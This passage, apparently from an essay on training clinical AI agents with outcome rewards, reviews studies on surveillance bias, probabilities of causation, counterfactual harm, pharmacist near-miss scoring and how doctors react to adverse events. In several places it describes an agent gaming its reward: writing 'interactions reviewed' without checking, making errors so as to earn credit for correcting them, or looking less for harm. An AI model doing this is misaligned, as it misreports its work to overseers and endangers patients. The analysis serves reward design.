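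*Ultrasound surveillance for deep venous thrombosis and subsequent venous thromboembolism in adults* reviews studies of routine scans for clots after injury. In one observational study, most of the patients who received routine scans had needed surgery and had damage to blood vessels or the spinal cord. Comparing their outcomes with those of other patients would partly measure the effect of these injuries. The only randomised trial in the review, by contrast, had a low overall risk of bias.

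Randomisation balances patients' risk across groups only on average, and the balance is usually closer when more units are randomised. The Kenyan trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than individual patients, and its crude and adjusted results pointed in opposite directions. With an AI agent, a developer can randomise each encounter separately.

Detecting the prompt's effect on harm still takes many patients. In the worked example, clinicians already check half of the patients, including most of those at high risk, so a prompt that led them to check everyone would reduce harm only from 3.86% to 3.3%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two rates, detecting that difference takes about 17,000 patients in each group. Real harms are usually much rarer and would require even more patients.

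Randomising a reminder to check measures the effect of the reminder, which may differ from the effect of the check. An agent reminded about warfarin could ignore the reminder or become more cautious in general. The result is also an average over thousands of patients, so it doesn't identify the cases in which the agent failed to check.

An agent that learns from its own decisions already randomises to some extent. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same input can lead to a check one time and not the next. Among patients with the same input, hidden risk can't influence that choice. Rewarding the agent's own decisions by their outcomes therefore avoids the confounding in clinicians' records. But the developer would have to let a partly trained agent treat patients, and an agent that nearly always makes the same choice leaves few cases of the other choice for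 comparison.

### Harm that only a careful agent finds

In the example so far, every harm is recorded. In practice, someone often has to look for it, and people who look harder find more. Researchers call the resulting distortion surveillance bias.

In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) investigated this bias in the rate of blood clots after surgery, which American hospitals report as a measure of quality. Using insurance claims for 954,926 operations at 2,786 hospitals, they divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients for clots. The lowest group averaged 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The highest averaged 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. The clot rates were adjusted for patient risk.

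The group of hospitals that scanned most did about five times as many scans but found fewer than three times as many clots, as one would expect if it also scanned patients with weaker signs. Some hospitals may also have scanned more because more of their patients had symptoms. Hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% of patients compared with 93.3%) but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8).

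Because of this, an outcome reward could discourage an agent from looking for clots. Suppose two agents each care for 10,000 patients after surgery. The first rarely considers clots, and 150 patients develop one, of which 40% enter the record. The second routinely considers clots and prevents a third of them, but it finds 90% of the remaining 100. The record then contains 60 clots for the careless agent and 90 for the careful one. Kauffman's *More Post-Op VTE Imaging Lowers Hospital Quality Measure* quotes a similar warning from the researchers about hospitals, that such measures might "perversely encourage the wrong practices".

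The same thing could happen with the dizzy patient. An agent that orders an MRI finds small strokes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and if strokes count as bad outcomes, its score falls.

Randomised prompts don't solve this problem, because prompted agents may order more tests and so find more harm. The developer has to look equally hard for harm in both groups, for example by testing everyone on a schedule. This can find much more harm. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study of injured patients scanned weekly, in which doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots found.

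A developer could also count only harms that are hard to overlook. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared 16 studies and found that those with more CT scans reported more lung clots overall. For clots outside the smallest branches of the lung's arteries, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. These larger clots seem less sensitive to the bias, though 16 studies are too few to prove that they are free of it. But restricting the reward to severe harm leaves the agent with even fewer cases to learn from.

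### One case, two decisions

In a simulator, a developer can run the same patient twice with the same random events, once with the check and once without. If the patient comes to harm only in the run without the check, the omission caused the harm. Among the 1,000 high-risk patients of the worked example, 100 would come to harm without the check and 60 with it. If the check never causes harm itself, the paired runs would identify the 40 patients it protects. Patient risk can't confound the comparison because both runs have the same patient, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

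Ren and Liao did part of this with real records by changing the lactate values and rerunning their models. They could see how the recommended dose changed, but not what the new dose would have done to the patient. Records show only the outcome of the decision that was made, so a developer has to estimate the outcome of the alternative from other patients.

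## Can a check that prevented harm earn any credit?

When a patient on warfarin takes an antibiotic and doesn't bleed, the agent gets an outcome reward of 1. It gets the same reward whether it considered the drug interaction and chose a safer antibiotic, or never considered it and the patient was lucky.

To credit the careful agent, a developer would have to know what would have happened to the same patient without the check. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the check and one without it. The agent either makes the check or doesn't, so nobody ever sees both.

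Outcomes can reward a check that prevents harm, but only through averages over many patients. In the earlier two-group example, 5.5% of patients come to harm if clinicians check nobody and 3.3% if they check everyone. An agent that scores 1 for each patient who stays well therefore averages 0.945 without the check and 0.967 with it. As long as some comparable patients go unchecked, the difference between these averages shows the check's value, which no single patient's score can show.

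This works even for untraced checks, provided they change what the agent decides.

### What the averages say about one patient

Patients fall into four groups according to their two potential outcomes. The table shows two ways of dividing 1,000 patients among them. Both produce 55 harms without the check and 33 with it.

| Patient | If the check never causes harm | If the check causes as much harm as the rates allow |
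|---|---|---|
| Stays well either way | 945 | 912 |
| Comes to harm only without the check | 22 | 55 |
| Comes to harm either way | 33 | 0 |
| Comes to harm only with the check | 0 | 33 |

Suppose the check never causes harm. If no patient gets it, 55 come to harm, and the check would have kept 22 of them (40%) well. If every patient gets it, 967 stay well, 22 of them (about 2.3%) because of the check.

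Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper originally from 2000, derive the general formulas. With h₀ for the rate of harm without the check and h₁ for the rate with it, they become:

Probability of necessity = (h₀ − h₁) / h₀ = 0.022 / 0.055 = 40%

Probability of sufficiency = (h₀ − h₁) / (1 − h₁) = 0.022 / 0.967 ≈ 2.3%

The cause here is skipping the check. The probability of necessity is the chance that an unchecked patient who was harmed would have stayed well if checked. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a checked patient who stayed well would have been harmed without the check.

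According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used a similar calculation, holding someone responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above 50%. Skipping the check multiplies the risk by only 1.67, so a court using that rule would attribute none of the 55 harms to the skipped check, although it caused 22.

Both formulas require two assumptions. The first is no confounding, meaning that checked and unchecked patients face the same underlying risk. The second is monotonicity, meaning here that the check never causes harm. Monotonicity can easily fail. For example, the near-blocking warfarin alert described earlier delayed antibiotics that some patients needed.

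Without monotonicity, the formulas give only lower bounds. At the upper bounds, shown in the table's last column, the check would have saved all 55 patients who were harmed without it, and 55 of the 967 who stayed well with it would have been harmed without it. A randomised trial can't show which column is right, because it measures only the harm rates, 5.5% without the check and 3.3% with it, which are the same in both columns.

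Confounding requires another correction. In the two-group example, clinicians checked half of the patients, mostly those at high risk, and 3.86% of all patients came to harm. A developer who has both these records and the two rates from a trial can use different formulas, which still assume monotonicity:

Probability of necessity = (3.86% − 3.3%) / 1.4% = 40%

Probability of sufficiency = (5.5% − 3.86%) / 47.54% ≈ 3.4%

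Of all patients, 1.4% went unchecked and came to harm, and 47.54% were checked and stayed well. The probability of sufficiency rises because clinicians mostly checked people who had more to gain.

| What the developer has | Harmed, unchecked patient would have stayed well | Healthy, checked patient would have come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding, and a check that never harms | 40% | 2.3% |
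| No confounding, but a check that may harm | 40–100% | 2.3–5.7% |
| Confounded records, a trial, and a check that never harms | 40% | 3.4% |
| Confounded records, a trial, and a check that may harm | 40–100% | 3.4–8.6% |
| Confounded records alone | 0–100% | 0–100% |

Combining records with a trial occasionally settles an individual case. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 1.6% of people died with the drug and 1.4% without it, which suggests a probability of necessity of only 12.5%. But in the records, only 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who declined it. At the trial's 1.4% rate, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who declined it account for that whole number, so the two people who died after taking the drug would have survived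 without it. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and real data will rarely give such a definite answer.

A developer could turn the 2.3% into a reward by crediting the agent with 0.023 of a prevented harm for each checked patient who stays well. Over 967 such patients, this adds up to the correct total of 22. But the developer has to know which patients the agent checked. If the only evidence is a note saying "interactions reviewed", an agent could get the credit by writing the note without doing the check.

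### Why the credit fades as the agent improves

Rewarding the agent's decisions by their average outcome avoids the need for such notes, but it depends on the agent sometimes skipping the check. Suppose the agent makes the check with probability q. In a common setup, training adjusts an underlying score θ, and q equals 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ then improves the average reward at this rate:

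q(1 − q) × (h₀ − h₁)

The first factor is largest when the agent checks half of its patients and approaches zero as the agent checks nearly all of them. The second factor, the check's benefit, stays at 2.2 percentage points. The last column of the next table uses the earlier formula for comparing two rates, adjusted for groups of unequal size.

| Share of patients checked | q(1 − q) | Encounters needed to confirm the benefit |
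|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2,700 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 9,000 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 85,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.000999 | 840,000 |

These figures assume a check that prevents harm in one patient out of 45. If it prevents one harm in 331, like the average prescribing alert, there is much less evidence. An agent that makes the check 99% of the time misses 10 patients in 1,000, and at this lower rate they suffer about 0.03 preventable harms in total. When a simulator runs eight attempts at the same case, this agent makes the check in all eight about 92% of the time, so there is no attempt without the check for comparison.

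A fading signal is a problem only when something else favours skipping the check, since an agent that already checks 99% of patients has little left to learn. Suppose each harm lowers the reward by 1 and each check lowers it by 0.001, perhaps because the developer penalises long answers. If one check in 331 prevents a harm, a check avoids an average loss of about 0.003, three times its penalty, so on average training should still favour checking.

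In about 97% of batches of 1,000 encounters, none of the 10 unchecked patients suffers preventable harm. In those batches, skipping the check looks slightly better than doing it, setting aside harms with other causes. The other 3% show a large loss from skipping, which should outweigh those small advantages. But training methods often limit the size of each update to keep learning stable, which weakens these rare corrections.

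In the extreme case, every batch moves the policy by the same amount. The agent would then skip more and more checks until half of the batches contained a preventable harm, which happens when it skips about 229 checks in 1,000. An agent that once checked 99% of its patients would end up checking about 77%. Real training methods should do better, but how much better depends on how strongly they limit large updates.

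If the penalty for doing a check outweighs the harm it prevents, training will favour skipping the check even in the long run. This is reasonable if the penalty reflects a pharmacist's time, which other patients need. If the penalty is only for long answers, the developer has made the agent less safe in order to shorten its output.

### Leaving some patients unchecked

A developer could keep comparing checked and unchecked patients by making the agent skip the check for some patients chosen at random. The evidence then comes from harm to these patients. At 99% checking, confirming the benefit in the table takes 85,000 encounters. About 850 patients go unchecked, and about 19 of them come to harm that the check would have prevented. At 50% checking, confirming it takes only 2,700 encounters, but about 30 patients come to preventable harm.

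Researchers have debated a similar practice for clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk so that doctors can act on it. In a hold-out set, some patients' doctors don't receive the model's estimate, and developers retrain the model using only those patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) argues for choosing these patients at random, which would imitate a clinical trial, but also notes that they lose any benefit of the model.

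Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary, because a model that becomes inaccurate can harm the whole population. They compare three ways of choosing patients for a hold-out set. A simple random sample gives the most reliable data, but nobody in it has consented. Choosing whole hospitals or regions gives everyone in the same place the same care, but creates what they call "postcode lotteries". Volunteers have consented, but they tend to differ from other patients, so the retrained model may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues add that even consent may not justify a hold-out set if patients in it risk serious harm.

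Their argument is weaker for a clinical check whose benefit is already known. A patient in a hold-out set still has a doctor who can use all other information and offer every treatment, but a patient whose agent deliberately ignores a warfarin interaction may have nobody else looking for it. The developer could protect the unchecked patients by asking a pharmacist to check them, but the comparison would then measure only what the agent adds to a pharmacist's work.

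Randomly skipping a check is easier to defend when doctors don't know whether the check is worth making. For a minor interaction that triggers thousands of alerts, skipping the check for some patients might even spare them unnecessary changes in treatment. For warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the hospital data are already so strong that a developer could hardly justify randomly skipping that check.

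### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

When doctors act on a prediction model's warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. An agent rewarded for accurate warnings would have the same problem. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, describe how doctors' responses to a model's predictions can change the outcomes it was built to predict.

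Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 1,000 patients has a 10% risk of a bleed. Clinicians check all of them and cut the risk to 6%, so 60 patients bleed instead of 100. The model now appears to overestimate the risk. If its developers retrain it on these results, it will predict 6%. If clinicians act only on risks above 8%, they will stop checking these patients, and the number of bleeds will rise to 100.

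Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) warn of this mistake in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*. They argue that the model should predict the risk "if we do not intervene", which is one of the patient's potential outcomes. Estimating that risk from data on treated patients requires explicit causal assumptions.

Vaid and colleagues simulated the effects of retraining with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023), a model for predicting death lost 9 to 39% specificity after retraining, so it became worse at recognising patients who would survive. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the researchers recommended recording when and how predictions influence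 doctors, since most of the proposed remedies need this information. Such a record would be hard to keep for a check that leaves no trace.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the model's warnings raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the usual estimates were off by about 40% for sensitivity and about 65% for positive predictive value. The latter is the share of warned patients who go on to have the predicted outcome, so it falls whenever doctors prevent that outcome.

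Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented harms back to the count. In the example above, a developer would estimate how much the clinicians' response reduced bleeding, add the 40 prevented bleeds to the 60 that occurred, and recover the correct risk of 10%. In simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. But the correction depends on a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can test whether that estimate accounts for every hidden difference between treated and untreated patients.

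Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure and a predicted 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction, and retraining the model lowers its estimates for similar patients.

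Past missed checks could undermine a risk-adjusted reward. If clinicians or earlier agents rarely checked a certain kind of patient for a treatable danger, the records would show many deaths among such patients, and a model based on those records would treat the deaths as expected. A new agent that also skipped the check would lose little reward for each death.

### Counterfactual harm

An outcome reward is also the same whether the agent caused a patient's harm or it would have happened anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a way to include this distinction in an agent's objective. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, so a reward based on survival is the same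 for both. But half of those killed by treatment B would have survived without it, so B harms 10% of patients and A harms none.

Their definition compares the patient's actual outcome with the outcome under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Harm is the amount by which the default outcome would have been better, or zero if it would not have been. Benefit is the amount by which the actual outcome is better, or zero if it is not. Average benefit minus average harm equals the improvement over the default, which is 30 percentage points for both treatment A (30% minus 0%) and treatment B (40% minus 10%). An agent can maximise its usual score minus λ times the harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids causing harm. Any λ above zero makes it prefer treatment A.

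The counterfactual harm of a missed check depends almost entirely on the default. If the default is not to check, an agent that skips the check has done what the default requires, so its counterfactual harm is zero even if the patient bleeds to death. If the default is to make the check and act on it, skipping it causes harm in 2.2% of patients in the running example, assuming the check itself never hurts anyone. Richens and colleagues suggest standard clinical practice as the natural default for judging negligent medical decisions. A developer who followed this advice would first have to specify which checks standard practice includes, as they would for a process reward.

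They tested the method on doses of the drug aripiprazole, using a model of its effects on symptoms from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The dose that most improved symptoms on average was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They found that a dose below the usual optimum could reduce counterfactual harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%. Harm here meant worse symptoms than the same patient would have had without the drug, so side effects counted only if they affected the symptom score. The calculation also relied on the model to estimate each patient's untreated symptoms.

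Richens and colleagues prove a broader result about objectives, such as an outcome reward, that depend only on the situation, the action and what actually happened. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in the environment would make maximising it lead to needless harm, even if the agent retrains. They don't show that such a change is likely. The result also relies on their definition of needless harm, which covers any action that causes more counterfactual harm than an alternative with at least as good an average result.

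Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether this is the right definition. Counterfactual harm depends on an outcome that nobody can observe, and even an ideal trial usually can't determine how often such harm occurs. They describe an alternative, interventionist harm, which occurs when a patient receives a treatment that has worse results on average than another option for people with the same known characteristics. By this standard, skipping the check is harmful because 5.5% is more than 3.3%, and nobody has to know which patients the check would have saved.

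Sarvet and Stensrud also object to reading "first, do no harm" as a rule that harming a patient is worse than failing to save one, since a patient can die either way. The objection matters here because a clinical check can save some patients and harm others. In the last column of the table of four patient types, the check saves 55 patients and harms 33. If the default is not to check, an agent with λ above about 0.67 would refuse to check, even though checking reduces total harm by 40%. In the other column, the check harms nobody and the same agent would always make it. A trial can't show which column is correct, so the agent's decision would rest on an assumption about that.

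Mueller and Pearl replied with a defense of counterfactual reasoning. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) then argued that the two approaches lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. Disagreement is still possible over cases like treatments A and B, which have equal survival rates. Many doctors would choose A, but a reward based on survival gives an agent no reason to prefer it.

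*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) is a later attempt to make the assumptions more explicit. It studies systems that give a human expert a shortlist of answers and require the expert to choose from it. Such a system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone chooses wrongly because of the shortlist. Under one assumption, which no experiment can verify, the frequency of harm is the share of cases in which the expert is right alone but the shortlist omits the right answer. Under a weaker assumption that experiments can test, the data give only a range for that frequency. In experiments with human predictions, the researchers found a trade-off between average accuracy and harm, so a developer who maximises accuracy may have to accept more cases in which the system misleads an expert.

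### Asking pharmacists what they prevented

Hospitals that want to credit prevention usually ask for an expert's estimate. If a pharmacist notices a dangerous prescription and has it changed before it hurts the patient, the error is called a near miss. Staff can report near misses, and reviewers can judge how likely each was to cause harm. This gives far more data than waiting for injuries.

*Implementation and pharmacoeconomic analysis of a clinical staff pharmacist practice model* (Nesbit, 2001) estimated that 4,959 pharmacist interventions at an academic medical centre over 12 months avoided adverse drug events that would have cost $488,436. *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital* (Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues, 2014) applied the same method to 4,257 interventions in Cork, Ireland. Each intervention received one of five scores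 for the probability that the patient would otherwise have had an adverse drug event.

| Judged risk | Score | Example of the problem | Interventions | Events counted as averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | A cheaper stomach medicine was available | 840 | 0 |
| Very low | 0.01 | A regular bone medicine was missing from the hospital chart | 683 | 7 |
| Low | 0.1 | An antibiotic was ordered twice a day instead of three times | 1,514 | 151 |
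| Medium | 0.4 | The metformin dose was too high for a patient with poor kidney function | 1,101 | 440 |
| High | 0.6 | Amiodarone was added without lowering the dose of digoxin | 119 | 71 |

The scores add up to about 670 averted events, or one for every six interventions, compared with one for every 331 prescribing alerts. Pharmacists should do better than alerts because they intervene only after they have found a problem. But part of the gap may come from the scoring scale. Two-thirds of the total comes from problems in the medium category, so if their true risk were 20% instead of 40%, the total would fall to about 450.

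One researcher scored all the interventions. Two academic pharmacists reviewed a random sample of 100, and the average agreement among the three was 0.744, which Gallagher and colleagues considered acceptable. But pharmacists making similar guesses doesn't show that 40% of the medium-risk patients would have come to harm. The hospital also had no record of how doctors responded to 69% of the interventions, yet the main estimate counted every intervention. Counting only the 30% with a recorded acceptance reduces the estimated return from €8.64 to €2.59 for every euro spent. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that the main figure may be too high.

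A developer could use the same scale to reward an agent, giving it 0.6 for catching a dangerous interaction and 0.01 for a trivial one. The agent would get its score immediately, without anyone being harmed. The score is a process reward weighted by an expert's guess about outcomes, so it can cover only hazards the expert recognises.

Giving credit for near misses also rewards an agent more for correcting an error than for avoiding it. If an agent drafts trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin and then replaces it, the correction counts as a near miss and scores highly. An agent that considers the interaction first and drafts nitrofurantoin has no near miss to report, so it gets no credit. Training on this score could teach an agent to make errors so that it can correct them. A developer can prevent this by crediting the agent only for catching other people's errors, but the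 agent then gets no credit for its own checks that leave no record.

Comparing whole groups of patients avoids these guesses. *The Clinical Pharmacist's Role in Preventing Adverse Drug Events* cites a hospital study by Leape in which preventable adverse drug events from medication orders fell by 66% when clinical pharmacists were involved. A comparison like this can credit pharmacists for problems they prevented but didn't report, but it credits the service as a whole and doesn't show which check prevented the harm.

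## What do clinicians learn when harm is the teacher?

Clinicians have always learned from harm to their own patients, at least informally. A doctor whose patient bleeds on warfarin usually hears about it and may hesitate before prescribing the drug again. Researchers can measure such reactions by using hospital records to compare how the same doctor treated other patients before and after the event.

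### Bleeds and strokes in Ontario

Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a common type of irregular heartbeat, but it also causes bleeding. A doctor can harm these patients by prescribing the drug or by withholding it. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) compared how doctors in Ontario responded to each kind of harm.

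The study included 530 doctors who had a patient with a major bleed on warfarin and who saw other patients with atrial fibrillation in both the 90 days before the bleed and the 90 days after. It compared the last of these other patients each doctor saw before the bleed with the first one seen after it. Fixed differences between doctors, such as training or general caution, can't explain the result because each doctor is compared only with himself or herself.

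The doctors prescribed warfarin to 48.5% of the patients they treated before the bleed and 41.9% of those they treated afterwards. After adjustment for the patients' risks, the odds of a prescription were 21% lower after the bleed. The researchers repeated the analysis for 704 doctors with a patient who had a stroke while not taking warfarin. Their prescribing hardly changed, from 36.9% of patients before the stroke to 35.9% after it. The table gives the adjusted odds ratios for prescribing warfarin to a later patient, with 95% confidence intervals.

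| Days since the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.00) | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.79) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.81) | 1.22 (0.96 to 1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.97) | 1.23 (0.96 to 1.58) |

Prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, a group of heart and blood pressure drugs, did not change significantly after either event, so the doctors were not just prescribing less of everything.

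Harm from an action changed what doctors did, but harm from an omission had no clear effect. A missed check is an omission, so harm may do little to teach clinicians to make the check. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors regret harm they caused by acting more than harm they failed to prevent. Doctors may also see a stroke as the disease taking its course. Choudhry and colleagues didn't ask the doctors for their reasons, so both explanations are guesses.

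The asymmetry is less certain than the first two rows of the table suggest. The stroke analysis could reliably detect only an increase of about 30% in the odds of prescribing, and its later estimates were in that direction. In the last period, the odds were 23% higher after a stroke, compared with 28% lower after a bleed. The researchers assigned each patient to the doctor who billed for most of the patient's heart care after the event, so some of these doctors may never have heard about the stroke or the bleed.

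### Was prescribing less warfarin a good lesson?

Doctors prescribed less warfarin after a patient bled, which was probably not an improvement because it moved them further from the guidelines. About 92% of the patients were at high risk of stroke by the guidelines of the time, and Choudhry and colleagues note that only 30 to 60% of suitable patients were taking warfarin.

A doctor also learns little from one bleed about a drug that researchers have studied in large trials. Suppose a doctor's knowledge of warfarin is equivalent to having followed 1,000 patients for a year and seen 20 bleed. One more patient who bleeds raises the estimated risk from 2.0% to 2.1%. Yet three to six months after a bleed, patients were about 26% less likely to receive warfarin, a fall of 12 percentage points.

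The study did not track the later patients' outcomes, but a hypothetical example gives an idea of the possible harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients without warfarin have a stroke each year, and that the drug would prevent 30 of these strokes but cause 10 major bleeds. If 120 fewer patients in every 1,000 receive it, there are 3.6 more strokes and 1.2 fewer major bleeds a year.

Some doctors may have learned something more useful than avoiding warfarin, but the study measured only prescriptions. A doctor who kept prescribing the drug but began to ask about other medicines, or to test the INR more often, would count as unchanged. The study therefore shows that doctors avoided warfarin more often, but not whether any became better at the checks that make it safer.

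### Switching after a difficult birth

Obstetricians also seem to change how they deliver the next baby after a patient is harmed. In a 2021 study in *Science*, the health economist Manasvini Singh examined 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two academic hospitals over 21 years. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, complications in a caesarean raised the chance that the doctor's next delivery would be vaginal by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Complications in a vaginal delivery raised the chance that the next would be a caesarean by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

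These changes are small, but there is no good medical reason for them. Two women who give birth one after the other under the same doctor usually have little else in common. In a commentary on the study, *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, Li and Colby (2021) call the doctors' rule "win-stay-lose-shift". They point out that it would make sense if the second patient closely resembled the first, since the first delivery would then show what might go wrong in the second.

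The timing makes it unlikely that the doctors were learning anything general. Complications in the most recent delivery had an effect, but those two, three or four patients earlier did not. The effect also disappeared when the two deliveries were more than 72 hours apart, whereas a doctor who had learned when a caesarean is dangerous should still know it the following week. *What Passed is Past?* (Singh, 2019), an earlier version of the work, interpreted the rapid fading as a sign that doctors initially overreact.

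In Ontario, by contrast, the reaction lasted for up to a year. One possible reason is that obstetricians see complications happen, while news of a bleed may take weeks to reach the doctor treating the patient's heart. The two studies also measured different things, since a doctor can decide never to prescribe warfarin but must deliver every baby, either vaginally or by caesarean.

Li and Colby report that switching was followed by a higher probability of death for the mother or baby, fewer discharges straight home and more outpatient visits, although the effects were small. More experienced doctors switched more often, so years of feedback from their own patients hadn't stopped them from doing it.

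### Looking for clots after finding one

Both of these studies measured a choice of treatment. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) measured whether doctors tested breathless patients for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), which is closer to a clinical check. A doctor can consider a clot and reasonably decide against a test, but a higher rate of testing suggests that doctors are considering clots more often or taking them more seriously.

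Ly used records of 416,720 visits to 7,370 emergency doctors at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Doctors tested 9.0% of breathless patients for a clot. In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed a clot, that doctor's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34), or about 15% of the usual rate. The reaction seems specific to clots, because clot testing did not rise after a doctor diagnosed a collapsed lung, and doctors who had just found a clot did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays.

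The increase was not statistically significant in any of the next five ten-day periods. It may have persisted, though, because each period's confidence interval included an increase of 1.4 points. Over the whole 60 days, testing was 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before the diagnosis.

Nobody knows whether the extra tests helped patients. They may have brought doctors closer to the right testing rate if doctors usually test too little, but they were needless if doctors already test enough. Ly couldn't determine which was true by comparing how many tests found a clot before and after the diagnosis, because the study's design excluded diagnosed clots from the earlier period. The later tests were therefore bound to look better at finding clots.

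Of the three results, this is the most encouraging for the idea that doctors can learn a check from cases, but it doesn't show them learning from harm. The doctors had found the clot and had a clear diagnosis within hours, which is much better feedback than a doctor gets after sending home a patient who later collapses elsewhere.

### Judging a decision by how it ended

People draw the wrong lesson from harm partly because of outcome bias, which also affected the supervisors of trainee doctors described earlier. In the classic demonstration, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived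 and −0.05 when he died.

In another case, a doctor had to choose between two diagnostic tests, either of which would lead to successful treatment in about 59% of patients. In the version where the test pointed to the more treatable disease, the same choice received an average rating of −0.07 when treatment succeeded and −1.30 when it failed. The bias did not appear in ratings of a decision to order a worthless test, which were about the same whether or not the patient was cured.

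Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and even among them, average ratings were higher after success (1.71 compared with 0.96).

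A bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the evaluator knows less than the person who decided. But Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the doctor knew, including the 8% risk, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. An agent that writes "interactions reviewed" without reviewing anything fits that description well.

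One bad outcome is weak evidence that a check was skipped. Suppose an agent skips a check for 20% of patients, and that skipping it raises the risk of harm from 3.3% to 5.5%, as in the running example. If a patient comes to harm, the probability that the agent skipped the check rises from 20% to 29%, so the agent still probably made it. If the patient stays well, the probability of a skipped check falls to 19.6%. A reviewer who knows nothing else should therefore become slightly more suspicious after a patient is harmed and hardly less suspicious after a patient stays well.

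Over many cases, these small differences add up. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, where you learn something about the deck from each draw. If you already know the deck is ordinary, you learn nothing about it from another red card. Similarly, clinicians already know that warfarin carries a risk of bleeding, so they learn little from one more bleed.

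### Lawsuits

A lawsuit turns a judgement about one outcome into a punishment. Baron and Hershey partly defend this. Courts usually can't establish exactly what a doctor knew or considered, so the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent the doctor was. Punishing people more for worse consequences may also set a clearer precedent for others.

The main worry is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or avoid treatments mainly to protect themselves from blame. Ly cites an earlier study in Florida, where doctors immediately ordered more scans after someone filed an injury report against a colleague in their practice, but the increase did not last. Ly suggests that the report may have made lawsuits easier to imagine. The extra scans, like the extra clot tests, could have been wasteful or overdue.

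Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain such reactions. Patients can't sue VA doctors in civil court for malpractice, but those doctors still tested more after finding a clot.

Yusuke Nakamura cited the Ontario study in an opinion written for a Japanese health ministry committee on a plan to compensate patients for the side effects of cancer drugs. He warned that if officials had to rule on whether a doctor had used a drug properly, an unfavourable ruling could lead to a lawsuit, and doctors might withhold treatment to avoid that risk. The fall in warfarin prescriptions after a bleed gave him reason for concern, though he conceded that the situations were not the same. He still favoured starting a limited scheme, partly because it would reveal such problems.

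### Rankings and the patients who are turned away

Doctors and hospitals ranked by outcomes can improve their rank by giving better care or by choosing healthier patients. The earlier example of 1,000 high-risk and 1,000 low-risk patients shows how strong the incentive to choose healthier patients can be.

| What the doctor does | Patients treated | Patients harmed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
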